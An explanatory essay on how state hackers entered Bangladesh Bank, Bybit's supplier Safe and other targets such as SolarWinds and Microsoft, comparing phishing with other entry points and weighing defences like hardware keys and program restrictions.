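In February 2016, intruders sent payment orders for nearly $1 billion from inside Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and stole about $81 million. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. US authorities attribute both thefts to North Korea.

The intruders got into Bangladesh Bank by sending spear-phishing emails to its staff. To rob Bybit, they first compromised a software developer at one of its suppliers, then used the supplier's website to trick Bybit's staff into approving the theft.

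### A job application to a central bank

The fullest public account of the Bangladesh Bank theft is the US Department of Justice affidavit against Park Jin Hyok, which links the theft to the Sony attack through shared email accounts. In it, the FBI's Nathan Shields alleges that a member of the hacking group looked up banks in Bangladesh on 7 and 8 October 2014, while the group was still inside Sony's network. On 27 January 2015 someone researched Bangladesh Bank and one of its employees, who later received a phishing message.

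Two days after that search, a member of the group read about cover letters and ways to exploit PDF files. The same day, the same account sent ten emails to sixteen addresses at the bank. The sender called himself Rasel Ahlam and wrote that he was "extremely excited about the idea of becoming a part of your company". He asked for an interview and linked to his CV. On 23 February the group sent two more emails with almost the same text to ten recipients.

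These messages barely meet Shields's own definition of spear phishing as tailored to the recipient. They do not mention a vacancy or the bank's name, and they refer to the central bank as a company. In August the group sent the same text from new accounts to employees of several other Bangladeshi banks. It had registered the accounts under the name Aflam but still signed the emails Ahlam, apparently by mistake. The pretext was still sensible, because employers regularly get unsolicited applications and somebody has to open them.

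Between 29 January and 24 February, at least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file. Two belonged to people who had received the email, and the third to someone in the group's address book. Shields treats this as proof that the lure worked, although elsewhere he says only that the links "may have hosted" the malware that let the group in. Investigators found an implant dating from March on the network, so the intruders very probably entered through the emails.

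### From an employee's computer to the payment system

The implant disguised its traffic as ordinary encrypted web traffic, which many security systems let through because they treat it as unreadable. It could move files in and out, pack them into archives and run some programs, but it did not yet give the attackers access to the bank's money.

Bangladesh Bank kept dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and paid money out of it by sending instructions over SWIFT, a network that banks around the world use to exchange payment orders. The New York Fed would act on orders from Bangladesh Bank's own SWIFT system, so the intruders had to reach that system, pass as employees who could authorise payments, and write orders that other banks would accept.

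The thieves also needed somewhere to send the money. In May 2015, nine months before the theft, someone opened accounts under fictitious names at one or more banks in the Philippines. The false orders later listed these names and account numbers.

The group studied banking as well as computers. Late in 2015 someone using an account that had been accessed from North Korea read an online SWIFT user guide and looked up the identification codes of a bank in Vietnam and of a correspondent bank, which passes payments between other banks. In December the group sent fraudulent orders from the Vietnamese bank. Shields concludes that the group understood correspondent banking and used that knowledge in its orders.

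Shields says little about what happened inside Bangladesh Bank between March 2015 and January 2016. The intruders may have needed those months to find the SWIFT system. They may also have been busy with other targets, because the group was inside a bank in the Philippines from November to January and was attacking a South American currency exchange at about the same time.

On 20 January 2016 the intruders installed a second implant, called NESTEGG, which ran in the computer's memory and left almost nothing on the hard drive. If it detected a shutdown, it copied an installer back to the drive so that it could start again later. On 29 January the intruders moved through the network and reached the server at the centre of the bank's SWIFT operations.

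They tried to log in to it at least four times. In one attempt they used the name of the South American currency exchange, which had no account at Bangladesh Bank. Shields thinks the person typing had confused two victims. The mistake suggests that people were typing these commands by hand and working on several thefts at once.

### Hiding the orders

In early February 2016, the intruders sent payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Bangladesh Bank's own system had created and authenticated the messages, so nothing in them was forged. But the bank recorded every order both in a database and on paper, and an employee who looked at either record would have seen the theft.

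The intruders had software ready for both. After a small change to the SWIFT software disabled its protection against editing the database, one program deleted the false orders. Another had the same name as the tool that prepared messages for the printer, so it could intercept and change the confirmations. The Vietnamese bank read its PDF records in Foxit Reader, so the group installed a fake version that altered the incriminating pages before the employee saw them. To write this software, the intruders had to know each bank's office routine, which they are unlikely to have learned from a job application.

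The hackers had also scheduled an instruction for 6 a.m. on 6 February to erase the program they had used to delete the orders. Bank employees happened to shut down the server on 5 February. The instruction failed when the server restarted the next day, and investigators found the program intact.

About $81 million reached the accounts in the Philippines. The thieves laundered it through other bank accounts, a money-transfer business and casino junkets, which bring gamblers to casinos and often handle their money. Most of it was still missing in 2018. A bank in Sri Lanka stopped another $20 million before the intended recipient could collect it. Shields does not say what made that bank suspicious, or what stopped the remaining orders, worth more than $800 million.

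An international payment passes through several banks, and the intruders controlled only the first. They could therefore deceive Bangladesh Bank's staff and take over its payment system, and still lose most of the money because of decisions by people in other countries whom they could not influence. Later in 2016, the same group used nearly identical methods to steal about $100 million from a bank in Africa, but the banks that received the money returned it when the victim asked.

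### The supplier's developer

Cryptocurrency transfers don't pass through an intermediary like the bank in Sri Lanka. In practice, whoever can produce the right cryptographic signature controls the coins, and nobody can cancel a transfer once the network has recorded it. Bybit kept a large part of its coins in a "cold wallet", whose signing keys stay off the internet. To prevent any single employee from emptying the wallet, Bybit used multi-signature approval. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) reports that a transfer needed signatures from three of six people. The signers prepared and approved transfers on a website run by a supplier, Safe.

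Safe hired Mandiant to investigate, and they traced the theft to the laptop of a Safe developer, one of very few people at the company with a high level of access. According to their findings, quoted in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), the developer downloaded a software project on 4 February that was named as if it were a stock-investment simulator. The project used Docker, a common tool for packaging programs so that they run on any computer. It contacted a web address with a name about stock prices, registered two days earlier.

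Nobody has published the message that led the developer to the project. Safe said the developer was probably deceived through social engineering, and Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* states this as fact. The security company Elastic infers it from the program's behaviour and the fact that it ran from the downloads folder, and suggests that the contact came through Telegram or Discord. In earlier cases, the same hackers had approached developers on Telegram and asked for help with a faulty Docker project.

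Changpeng Zhao, the former head of the rival exchange Binance, complained that Safe's first explanation "uses vague language to brush over the issues" and asked how the developer's machine had been hacked, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. Safe later gave more detail, but heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* notes that gaps would remain because the intruders had deleted their malware and command history. The best explanation of the evidence is that a developer was deceived, but outsiders cannot judge how convincing the deception was.

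If the approach was like the earlier ones, it suited its target well. Developers download and run other people's code as part of their work, and a request for help with a bug gives them a reason to do it immediately. The sender does not have to hide that the file is a program, because the recipient expects one. The Sony intruders had disguised theirs.

### Past the second login step

According to Elastic, the intruders had access by 5 February to Safe's account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider that hosted its website. Safe protected the account with multi-factor authentication, but the intruders did not have to defeat it.

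The developer had logged in normally, including the second authentication step, and the laptop held the temporary tokens that keep a user logged in. Malware on the laptop let the intruders take over the open sessions, and AWS treated their commands as the developer's. A hardware security key would probably not have helped, because it protects the login and the intruders took over the sessions after that point.

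The intruders matched their activity to the developer's working hours so that it would look routine, but they disguised their connections less carefully. These came through a commercial VPN service and carried a label identifying the operating system as Kali Linux, which is made for security testing. The intruders also used Mythic, a freely available program for controlling hacked computers. An alert administrator might have questioned the Kali Linux connections, since the developer used a Mac.

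### A page altered for one customer

On 19 February the intruders changed the code of Safe's website. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, by Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) of the security consultancy NCC Group, reconstructs what the new code did. The code contained a list of Bybit addresses and acted only when one of Bybit's signers was about to approve a transaction from the cold wallet.

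On 21 February Bybit's staff began what they thought was a routine internal transfer. When a signer approved it, the altered page saved a copy of the real transaction and sent a false one to the signer's wallet to sign. It then put the real transaction back on the screen, with the signature for the false one attached. Rivas and colleagues think the next signers therefore saw the transfer they expected.

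Bybit's wallet was a small program on the Ethereum blockchain that looked up its rules, including the three-signature requirement, in a second program at another address. The false transaction moved no money itself, but by signing it the signers unknowingly authorised changing that address to one holding a program the intruders had written. The intruders could then empty the wallet without anyone's approval. Curvegrid reports that they did so within 13 blocks, which is less than three minutes at Ethereum's usual pace. Citing the forensic firm Sygnia, Sikder (2025) reports in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* that the altered code disappeared from Safe's website two minutes after the theft.

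### Why three approvals were no better than one

Multi-signature approval guards against a single dishonest employee or stolen key because the signers check the transaction separately. At Bybit, each signer had a separate key, but they all relied on the same web page to see what they were signing, so one alteration to the page deceived all of them. The blockchain accepted the transaction because the signatures were valid.

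Apart from the page, the signers could also check the transaction on the screen of a hardware wallet, the device that holds a signer's key. Rivas and colleagues compared how the real and false transactions would have looked on some of these devices. The two differed, but the important part appeared as a long string of characters that few people could interpret. One field showed that Bybit's wallet was about to run an outside program with the wallet's own authority. This should have been a warning, but Bybit had legitimately approved a transaction of that type on 14 January. It is not known which devices the signers used, and some models would have shown them even less.

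Bybit and Safe each published findings suggesting that the fault lay elsewhere. Bybit announced that Sygnia and a second firm, Verichains, had found no sign of intruders in Bybit's systems. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) stated that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in the wallet's programs or the website's source code. Both claims can be true, but they don't help much in judging whether the theft was preventable.

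Rivas and colleagues found fault with both Safe and Bybit. If their reconstruction is right, Safe's server accepted signatures that did not match the transactions they were attached to, and Safe added a check for this after the theft. Bybit used a wallet that could do far more than Bybit needed. A simpler wallet, able only to transfer coins, could not have run outside programs and could have described each transfer in plain words. Rivas and colleagues also suggest that an internal service that checked every transaction against fixed rules, rather than relying on what a person saw on a screen, might have stopped the theft.

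### Tracing the coins and naming the thieves

Anyone can follow Ethereum and Bitcoin transactions, since both ledgers are public. In early March 2025 Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that more than 77% of the stolen money was still traceable, 20% had "gone dark" and 3% had been frozen, according to The Hacker News. The thieves had converted most of it into bitcoin and spread it over 6,954 wallets. Tracing the money did little to recover it. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven governments that includes the United States, Japan and South Korea, reports in *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) that by September the thieves had turned all of it into ordinary currency. That cannot be quite right if the 3% stayed frozen, but there is little doubt that they cashed out most of the money.

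FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), a public notice issued on 26 February, within five days of the theft, blames North Korean activity that the bureau calls TraderTraitor. In the notice, the FBI lists more than fifty Ethereum addresses and asks exchanges to block money from them, but does not explain how it reached its conclusion. Some of the supporting evidence is public. A blockchain investigator known as ZachXBT connected the coins' movements to North Korean hackers, and Safe and Mandiant also identified TraderTraitor. The eleven governments cite the FBI's notice for the attribution, so their report adds less independent support than eleven separate findings would.

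Shields calls the Bangladesh Bank thieves the Lazarus Group, and Safe used the same name for the Bybit thieves. Security companies apply the name loosely to North Korean hackers, so its use in both cases does not show that the same individuals, or even the same office, carried out both thefts.

### Applicants, recruiters and employees

Since posing as a job applicant in 2015, North Korean hackers have used employment as a cover in other ways. In a campaign that researchers call Contagious Interview, they pose as recruiters and send software developers a coding exercise with malware hidden in it, which a developer looking for work has good reason to run. Other North Koreans take real jobs as programmers and need no malicious link to get into a network, because their employers give them logins. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that North Korea had sent IT workers to at least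 eight countries, with 1,000 to 1,500 of them in China, and that they relied on helpers abroad to get work and send their earnings home. Most of this work brings in wages, but the team also attributes some thefts to IT workers. Those it lists for early 2024 include $3.85 million from one cryptocurrency project and $278,000 from another, much smaller than the $290 million that TraderTraitor took from the company PlayDapp in a single theft that February.

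These operations have continued since the team's report came out in October 2025. Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) quotes the US government as saying in January that North Korea had stolen a further $400 million in cryptocurrency since October, bringing the 2025 total to more than $2 billion. The US figure does not separate thefts that began with a false recruiter from other thefts.

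### What changed between the two thefts

The known lure to Safe was aimed much more narrowly than the one to Bangladesh Bank. The group sent its job application to as many as 26 addresses at the bank before the implant appeared, and it reused the text for other banks. The only known target at Safe had unusual access, and the task fitted that person's profession. But this comparison somewhat overstates how selective the later operation was. Investigators could count the 2015 emails because they had the senders' accounts, while any developers who ignored an approach in 2025 have left no public trace.

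The intruders also worked much faster against Bybit. They spent about a year in Bangladesh Bank's network, but the Bybit theft came only 17 days after the developer's download. This may be partly because they could do much of their research without breaking in. Bybit's past transactions were on a public blockchain, where anyone could see how it moved money out of the cold wallet and which kinds of instruction its signers had approved. Nobody outside Bangladesh Bank could have seen how it printed its SWIFT confirmations.

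Like the RSA intruders, the thieves who stole from Bybit in 2025 reached it through a company it trusted, Safe. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team describes the same approach in the 2024 thefts from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin and the Indian exchange WazirX. Training Bybit's staff to recognise malicious messages would not have kept the intruders out of Safe.

The two thefts differ most in what the intruders needed from employees. At Bangladesh Bank, they could send orders without the staff, and their software only had to keep people from noticing. At Bybit, they did not have the signers' keys, so they had to deceive three people into signing. They hijacked sessions at Safe and altered its website to show the signers a transaction they had no reason to refuse. This was the operation's second lure, after the message to the developer, and building it took most of the skill.

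## State intrusions that began without phishing

The intruders at RSA, Sony, the Ukrainian electricity distributors, the Democratic Party, Bangladesh Bank and Bybit's supplier all seem to have got in by deceiving somebody, but several equally serious intrusions since 2020 began in other ways. These began with a software update, flaws in email servers and network devices, a stolen cryptographic key or a guessed password. The US government blames Russia or China for all of these intrusions, and both deny it.

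### The SolarWinds update

In 2020 thousands of organisations installed a backdoor through a routine update to Orion, a SolarWinds program that IT departments use to monitor their networks. Intruders had planted a tool in SolarWinds's systems. When the company built a new version of Orion, the tool replaced one source file with a copy containing the backdoor and then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the finished program with its own certificate and began sending it out in March 2020.

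Up to 18,000 customers installed the update. Its signature was genuine, so checking it would not have exposed the backdoor. The backdoor waited up to two weeks before contacting its controllers, who then chose which customers to exploit further. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the intruders had exploited in this way. In April 2021 the US government attributed the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. It also identifies the SVR with APT29, the group that had entered the Democratic National Committee's network in 2015.

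It is still unclear how the intruders got into SolarWinds itself. In 2021 the company said the most likely explanations were an unknown flaw in another firm's product, password guessing, and social engineering such as targeted phishing. A SolarWinds employee may therefore have been phished, even though the customers were not.

### The Exchange flaws

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft released fixes for four zero-days in Exchange, the email server software that many organisations run on their own machines. Intruders had been exploiting the flaws since January, without needing any employee to open or click anything. One flaw made the server treat an outsider's request as its own, so the intruder did not need a password. The others let intruders install a web shell, a small script that accepts commands through an ordinary web address.

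Microsoft attributed the first attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called Hafnium. Around the time the fixes came out, many other intruders began using the same flaws. ESET counted at least ten hacking groups doing so, and Krebs reported at least 30,000 victims in the United States. Installing the fix closed the flaws but did not remove web shells already there. In April a court allowed the FBI to delete web shells from hundreds of privately owned servers.

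### A stolen key and a guessed password

In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and says is based in China began reading email at the US State Department and other organisations. Its victims included the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. When a user logs in, Microsoft issues a token signed with a secret key, and the mail service accepts the signature as proof that the login took place. Storm-0558 had obtained one of these keys, so it could sign its own tokens. The key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts, but because of a programming error the service accepted it for business and government mail too.

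The key Storm-0558 used was more powerful than the seeds stolen from RSA. An intruder with a seed still needed the employee's username and PIN, whereas Storm-0558 could enter a mailbox without any secret the user knew. Phishing-resistant authentication would not have helped, because the intruders bypassed the login.

Microsoft has never established how the group got the key. In September 2023 it suggested that a crash report containing the key had ended up on a network that the group could reach through an engineer's hacked account. The following March it admitted it had not found any such report. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft did not know how or when the key was stolen. So although the group stole the email without deceiving anyone, it may have used deception to get the key.

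On 12 January 2024, Microsoft found an intrusion in its own network by APT29, which it calls Midnight Blizzard. In late November 2023, the group had used password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. One password worked on an old test account that had no second login step. From there the group took over a test application that still had extensive rights in Microsoft's main corporate system, and used it to read the mail of senior managers and of security and legal staff. At first it searched for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard.

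Guessing the password took very little skill. The intruders limited the number of attempts and sent them through home internet connections to avoid standing out. It was harder to notice what a forgotten application could do.

### Routers and VPN appliances

A company's edge devices, such as routers, firewalls and VPN appliances, sit between its network and the internet. They have to accept connections from outside, so an intruder can attack them directly. Most cannot run the security software that monitors ordinary computers.

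US agencies warned in February 2024 that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications companies, in some cases at least five years earlier. They believe it wants to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis, and that it usually enters through flaws in edge devices. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) provides limited supporting evidence. In January 2024, a group that Mandiant tentatively links to Volt Typhoon was scanning for Ivanti VPN appliances, days after Ivanti disclosed two serious flaws in them. One flaw let attackers bypass the login, and the other let them run commands. Mandiant did not see this group succeed, but by April it knew of eight groups that had exploited flaws in these appliances, five of them suspected Chinese espionage groups.

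The best-described intrusions through network devices are those of Salt Typhoon, which spied on telephone and internet companies in the United States and elsewhere. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher reports on a group whose activity is "generally consistent" with Salt Typhoon's. The group got in through flaws in exposed routers and VPN products. It then relied mainly on the devices' built-in functions, though it also had a toolkit made for such equipment. It created administrator accounts, opened extra channels for remote login, and used the routers' diagnostic tools to record passing traffic. Some of that traffic contained unencrypted passwords, which the group used to get further into the network.

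The group looked for machines that carried sensitive communications so that it could record those too. It collected the recordings on devices at the edge of the network, where monitoring was weaker, and sent them out from there. Because a phone company's routers carry other people's communications, the group could spy on people without writing to them or touching their computers.

Accounts of how Salt Typhoon gets in do not fully agree. In February 2025 Cisco Talos wrote that it had found signs that the intruders exploited a Cisco flaw, dating from 2018, in only one of the cases it had investigated. In the others they had logged in with real credentials, and it was unclear how they had obtained them. Talos and Mandiant probably worked for different victims, so both may be right. But the credentials could have been stolen through phishing emails, so those cases cannot be confidently counted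 as intrusions without phishing.

### What the investigators' figures count

Mandiant publishes the best-known figures on how intruders get in. They cover only the investigations in which it could identify the entry point:

| Entry point | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaw | 32% | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| Email phishing | 22% | 17% | 14% | 6% |
| Stolen credentials | 14% | 10% | 16% | 9% |

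Email phishing has clearly declined, but deception overall has declined less because voice phishing (deception by phone) has become more common. Kutscher's main examples are criminals who phoned employees or help desks and then extorted money from their companies.

SecurityWeek cautions that the sample consists only of Mandiant's clients. Results also varied by region. In 2025, exploited flaws accounted for 51% of the identified entry points in Europe, the Middle East and Africa but only 28% in the Americas.

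The figures also combine state and criminal activity. Of the groups Mandiant encountered in 2025, 16% engaged in espionage and 41% sought money, including six North Korean groups that steal for their government. Mandiant could not determine the aims of another 37%. These are shares of groups, not of intrusions, so they cannot be used to calculate how often spies rely on phishing.

The US telecoms company Verizon combines cases from many contributors in its annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*. Its *2025 DBIR Executive Summary* (2025) found that 17% of breaches were motivated by espionage and that 70% of those began with an exploited flaw. If Verizon assigned each breach to a single entry point, phishing was the entry point for at most 30% of the espionage breaches. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon's DBIR Reveals 34% Jump in Vulnerability Exploitation* (2025) reports that, among 9,891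 breaches of all kinds with a known entry point, 20% began with an exploited flaw and 16% with phishing.

The 70% figure is the most direct evidence that phishing is not the usual way in for states, but it is not firm. Espionage and state hacking are different categories, since Verizon also found a financial motive in about 28% of incidents involving state-sponsored attackers. Verizon attributes part of the rise in espionage cases to a change in its data contributors. ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, reported that Verizon said the growth came mainly from publicly known cases, and to that extent the figure describes only espionage that becomes public.

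Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) ranks exploited flaws as the most common entry point for the first time, at 31% of breaches. The figure covers October 2024 to November 2025 and again includes attackers of every kind.

### Why a list of famous cases cannot give a rate

A phishing email often survives as evidence, as the one sent to RSA did, and it makes a good story because there is a named employee whose mistake readers can imagine making. An exploited router may hold almost no evidence of the attack. Kutscher notes that such devices usually have just enough storage for their settings and programs. One Chinese group that attacks VPN appliances runs part of its malware only in memory and deletes the files it has used.

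A list of solved intrusions can overstate the share that began with phishing if investigators trace those cases more often than others. Suppose states carry out 100 intrusions, 40 through phishing and 60 through network devices, and investigators trace three-quarters of the phishing cases but only a third of the others. They solve 30 phishing cases and 20 device cases, so phishing appears to account for 60% of intrusions when the true share is 40%.

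Mandiant could not identify the entry point in 34% of the intrusions it investigated in 2024. Its 14% figure for email phishing that year is a share of the traced cases, or about 9% of all cases. If every untraced intrusion had begun with a phishing email, phishing's share of all cases would have been about 43%. The same calculation gives a range of 22% to 56% for exploited flaws.

Long espionage cases are especially likely to remain unsolved because the earliest logs are often gone. Kutscher notes that even 360 days of logs would not reach back to the start of an average BRICKSTORM case. Some intrusions never reach an investigator. The State Department noticed Storm-0558 because it had paid Microsoft for more detailed logs, which most customers did not have, and had written its own alert for unusual access to mail.

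The missing evidence can also hide phishing. Mandiant's stolen-credentials category typically covers cases in which the first sign of trouble is an intruder logging in with a valid password. Some of those passwords may have come from fake login pages that disappeared months earlier. The label can also depend on whose network the investigator examines. For Bybit, the theft was a supplier compromise, but the intrusion at the supplier probably began with a deceived developer.

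It is also hard to decide what counts as one case. The Exchange attacks were tens of thousands of intrusions if each victim counts separately, but only a few operations if each group's campaign counts once. Counting victims gives software flaws a larger share, because intruders can exploit the same flaw on thousands of machines. Phishing would probably account for a larger share of operations against targets chosen in advance, but nobody has published such a count.

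Like the earlier cases, the cases in this section are a weak sample, because they are famous and were chosen for how they began, in this case without phishing. They prove that a state can do very serious harm without deceiving anyone at the victim organization, but not how often states work this way.

### Choosing a way in

An intruder has to find or buy a zero-day, and may lose the use of it as soon as somebody notices. Phishing is cheap, but a zero-day in a widely used device can open many networks before the manufacturer fixes it, which spreads the cost across many targets. In 2025 a Chinese group that attacks VPN appliances used two zero-days in the same product within three months.

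Intruders without a zero-day can wait for someone else's to become public. After Palo Alto Networks disclosed a flaw in its firewall software in April 2024, Mandiant saw more than a dozen groups exploit it within two weeks. Many victims stay exposed for much longer. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. Exploiting an old flaw on an unpatched router can therefore take as little effort as sending a phishing email, if the target has such a router.

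Whether hackers use phishing also depends on where the information is. To collect many people's phone calls, they do better to start with a telecoms company's routers than with any employee's laptop. John Podesta's email was in a Gmail account, so without a flaw in Google's systems the hackers needed his password or a way into a session that was already open. Mandiant's figures for intrusions into cloud services, by criminals as well as states, fit this explanation. In 2025, 23% of these intrusions began with voice phishing, 15% with email phishing and only 6% with exploited flaws.

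Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard reached particular people's mail without phishing them, but only after finding serious mistakes at the company that ran the mail service. An intelligence agency cannot plan on finding such mistakes, which included a misplaced signing key. The BRICKSTORM intruders took a slower route, starting from network appliances and working inwards until they could read the mailboxes of developers, administrators and people whose work interested China.

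Phishing risks discovery because any recipient can report the message, and a report can warn everyone else who received one. An attack on a VPN appliance involves no email for anyone to report, which makes such devices attractive to spies who want to keep their access for years, as long as they choose few victims. The Exchange intruders gave up that advantage when they attacked servers in bulk.

Some state groups use both phishing and other methods. APT29 relied on phishing in 2015, and the US government and Microsoft hold it responsible for the SolarWinds operation and the password-guessing attack on Microsoft. In October 2024, months after Microsoft had removed it from the corporate network, APT29 was again sending spear-phishing emails to thousands of people at more than 100 organisations. APT28, which phished Podesta, has more recently combined credential phishing with a flaw in Microsoft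 Outlook. An email that exploited the flaw could make the recipient's computer leak login data on arrival, before anyone had read it, so the attack could target a particular person without having to deceive them.

Some intruders deceive people only when technical defences leave them little choice or when people are easier to reach than machines. Kutscher describes a suspected Iranian group that spies on aerospace and defence companies. It sends spear-phishing emails and often reaches its targets through suppliers with weaker defences. In one case, it used stolen credentials to log in to a virtual desktop that the target had set up for an outside vendor, bypassed the limits on which programs could run there, and moved into the target's own network.

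## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the six intrusions that began, or very probably began, with phishing. Times run from the first sign of entry to the theft, the wiping or the blackout.

| Case | Lure | People approached | Form of phishing | Zero-day | Time to goal | Follow-through | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2011 | Spreadsheet called "2011 Recruitment Plan" | Four, by one RSA count | Attachment that exploited a flaw | Yes, in Flash | Possibly under two weeks | Collect passwords, reach the SecurID data, send it out | RSA noticed the data leaving |
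| Sony Pictures, 2014 | Link to an "advertising video", signed with a real executive's name | Two known employees, plus people connected with the film | Program the victim had to run | None known | Two months | Map the network, copy files, write software to wipe it | The attackers announced themselves |
| Ukrainian power, 2015 | Office documents, one under the subject "Mobilization" | Many staff at some organisations, a few at others | Macros the victim had to enable | None found | More than six months | Steal passwords, cross to the control networks, learn three control systems | The power went off |
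| Democratic Party, 2016 | False Google alert to Podesta; message to the DCCC employee unpublished | Over 300 | Credential phishing | None known | Two days for Podesta's mail, about six weeks for the DNC's | For Podesta, only copying; for the committees, implants and a move between two networks | The committees noticed in about May |
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | Job application with a link to a CV | Up to 26 addresses | Link to a malicious file | None known | About a year | Reach the SWIFT server, write valid orders, falsify records | After the orders had gone out |
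| Bybit, 2025 | Unpublished; probably a request about a software project | One known, at the supplier Safe | Program the victim had to run | None known | 17 days | Take over cloud sessions, alter Safe's website, deceive three signers | After the coins had gone |

### Ordinary lures and repeated attempts

Most of the lures looked like routine office email. The ones sent to RSA and Bangladesh Bank were about hiring, and the group that attacked Sony also posed as a student looking for work. The approach to Safe's developer may be an exception, because the hackers probably tailored it closely to the developer's work.

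More careful lures did not reliably work better. Neither the personalised message to AMC's staff nor the later imitation of Ukrenergo is known to have led to a successful attack. But both arrived soon after a major attack made the news, so these cases can't show how much the quality of a lure matters.

The senders could also afford many failures. Suppose an email goes to 26 people, each with a 2% chance of opening the file. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them opens it is

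1 − 0.98^26 ≈ 41%

If 27 people receive a phishing email and each has a 10% chance of falling for it, the chance that at least one does is about 94%. This assumes that recipients act independently, whereas in practice one who reports the email can protect the others, but it shows why attackers benefit from collecting addresses. According to the affidavit in the US Department of Justice case against Park, his group used websites that find a company's email addresses, and by June 2015 one of its accounts had stored 37 addresses at Bangladesh Bank. The Grand Jury for the District of Columbia's *Indictment* (2018) alleges that the GRU's hackers targeted 76 addresses at the Clinton campaign's domain around 27 July 2016, four months after they had copied Podesta's mail.

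The RSA intruders wrote to far fewer people. With four recipients and a 10% chance of success with each, they would have had about a one-in-three chance of at least one success, though their zero-day exploit improved the odds.

### The distance from the first victim to the goal

Podesta is the only known first victim who clearly held what the intruders wanted. The others gave them access through a computer or a login, but the SecurID data, the SWIFT server and the circuit breakers were elsewhere. The Safe developer had unusual access to Safe's systems but no control over Bybit's coins.

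Deceiving someone does not always get intruders the information they want. In another case against GRU officers, the US Department of Justice alleges that some phished accounts lacked the necessary access and that other phishing attempts yielded no password. The GRU then allegedly turned to teams of technical intelligence officers. Three of the defendants, Yermakov, Malyshev and Badin, also face charges over the 2016 thefts from the Democrats.

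The attackers usually took longer to reach their goal after the phishing succeeded than they had spent on research and phishing beforehand, though not always by much. The Sony group sent lures for 23 days before the one that apparently worked, and the wiping came 60 days after that email. The same group first looked up banks in Bangladesh almost four months before emailing the central bank, then took another year to send the false orders. The GRU's hackers had been phishing Democrats for about four weeks when they wrote to the DCCC employee, and they began copying the DNC's mail about six weeks after first using her password.

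Elapsed time is a rough measure of effort, because these groups worked on several victims at once. Their work inside the networks is better evidence. Intruders wrote software for Sony's machines and Bangladesh Bank's printing routine, and those in Ukraine learned three control systems. In the DCCC and DNC networks, according to the indictment, X-Agent sent back thousands of keystroke records and screenshots, which someone had to search for useful material.

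The exceptions are Podesta's mailbox, which required almost no such work, and perhaps RSA, where the zero-day may have been the hardest part.

Intruders could rarely plan the whole operation, because each step depended on what they had found in the previous one. The GRU's hackers got a login to the DNC by recording a DCCC employee's keystrokes, and the group that attacked Sony probably collected the computer names for its wiping software while inside the company's network. The thieves who stole from Bybit depended less on what they found along the way, because the exchange's past transactions were public.

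### How a login can resist phishing

A code from a SecurID token or a phone app depends on a secret and the time, but not on where the user types it, so a fake page can pass the code on to the real site. Phishing-resistant authentication makes the response depend on the web address as well.

When an employee registers a hardware key with a site, the key creates two linked numbers. It keeps one of them, the private key, for use only at that site's address, and the site stores the other, the public key. A passkey works in the same way but can be stored on a phone or computer. At each login, the site sends a new random number, called a challenge. The browser adds the address of the page the user is really on, and the device signs both:

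response = Sign(private key, challenge, web address)

The site checks the device's response with the public key. On a fake page, the browser passes the fake address to the device, which finds no private key for it, so the login fails. Even if the device did sign, the response would contain the wrong address and the real site would reject it. The user has no code to type or read out over the phone, and does not have to notice that the address is wrong.

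Of the six cases, only the Democratic Party intrusion began with passwords typed into fake pages, so only there would requiring a hardware key at login have blocked the entry. Google already accepted hardware keys in 2016, but Podesta's staff would have had to change how they worked, because several aides read his mail and each would have needed a registered key.

In Ukraine, a key could have limited the damage, because an intruder logging in to the control network from elsewhere would have needed both the key and the employee's password. The key would have been less useful against an intruder who already controlled the employee's computer and could wait for the employee to connect.

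Intruders can also avoid the login, as they did at Safe in 2025 by taking over sessions that the developer had already opened. Others phone a help desk, pretend to be an employee who has lost a device, and ask for a new way to log in. Mandiant reports a rise in voice phishing, including such calls. In consent phishing, the user approves a malicious application on the real site, so the key has no wrong address to reject. Many services also accept a code from users who don't have their key with them, and intruders can use a fake page to collect that code. A company that issues keys therefore gets their full benefit only if it removes the weaker alternatives, including those at the help desk.

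### Patches, programs and macros

As far as the public record shows, installing available patches would not have blocked entry in any of the six cases. RSA's intruders used a flaw that had no patch. At Sony, in Ukraine and at Safe, the victims seem to have let the code run, and the Democrats typed in their passwords. The Bangladesh Bank case is less certain, because a member of the group read about PDF exploits on the day it sent the first emails. All six cases were chosen because they began with phishing, so they don't show that patching is ineffective in general. Prompt patching would have protected many later victims of the Exchange flaws.

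Restricting what employees' computers may run would have blocked more of these entries. Most office workers do not need to run programs from the internet, macros from strangers or Flash objects inside spreadsheets. Blocking all three would probably have stopped the known lures at RSA and Sony and the macro emails in Ukraine, whatever the recipient clicked.

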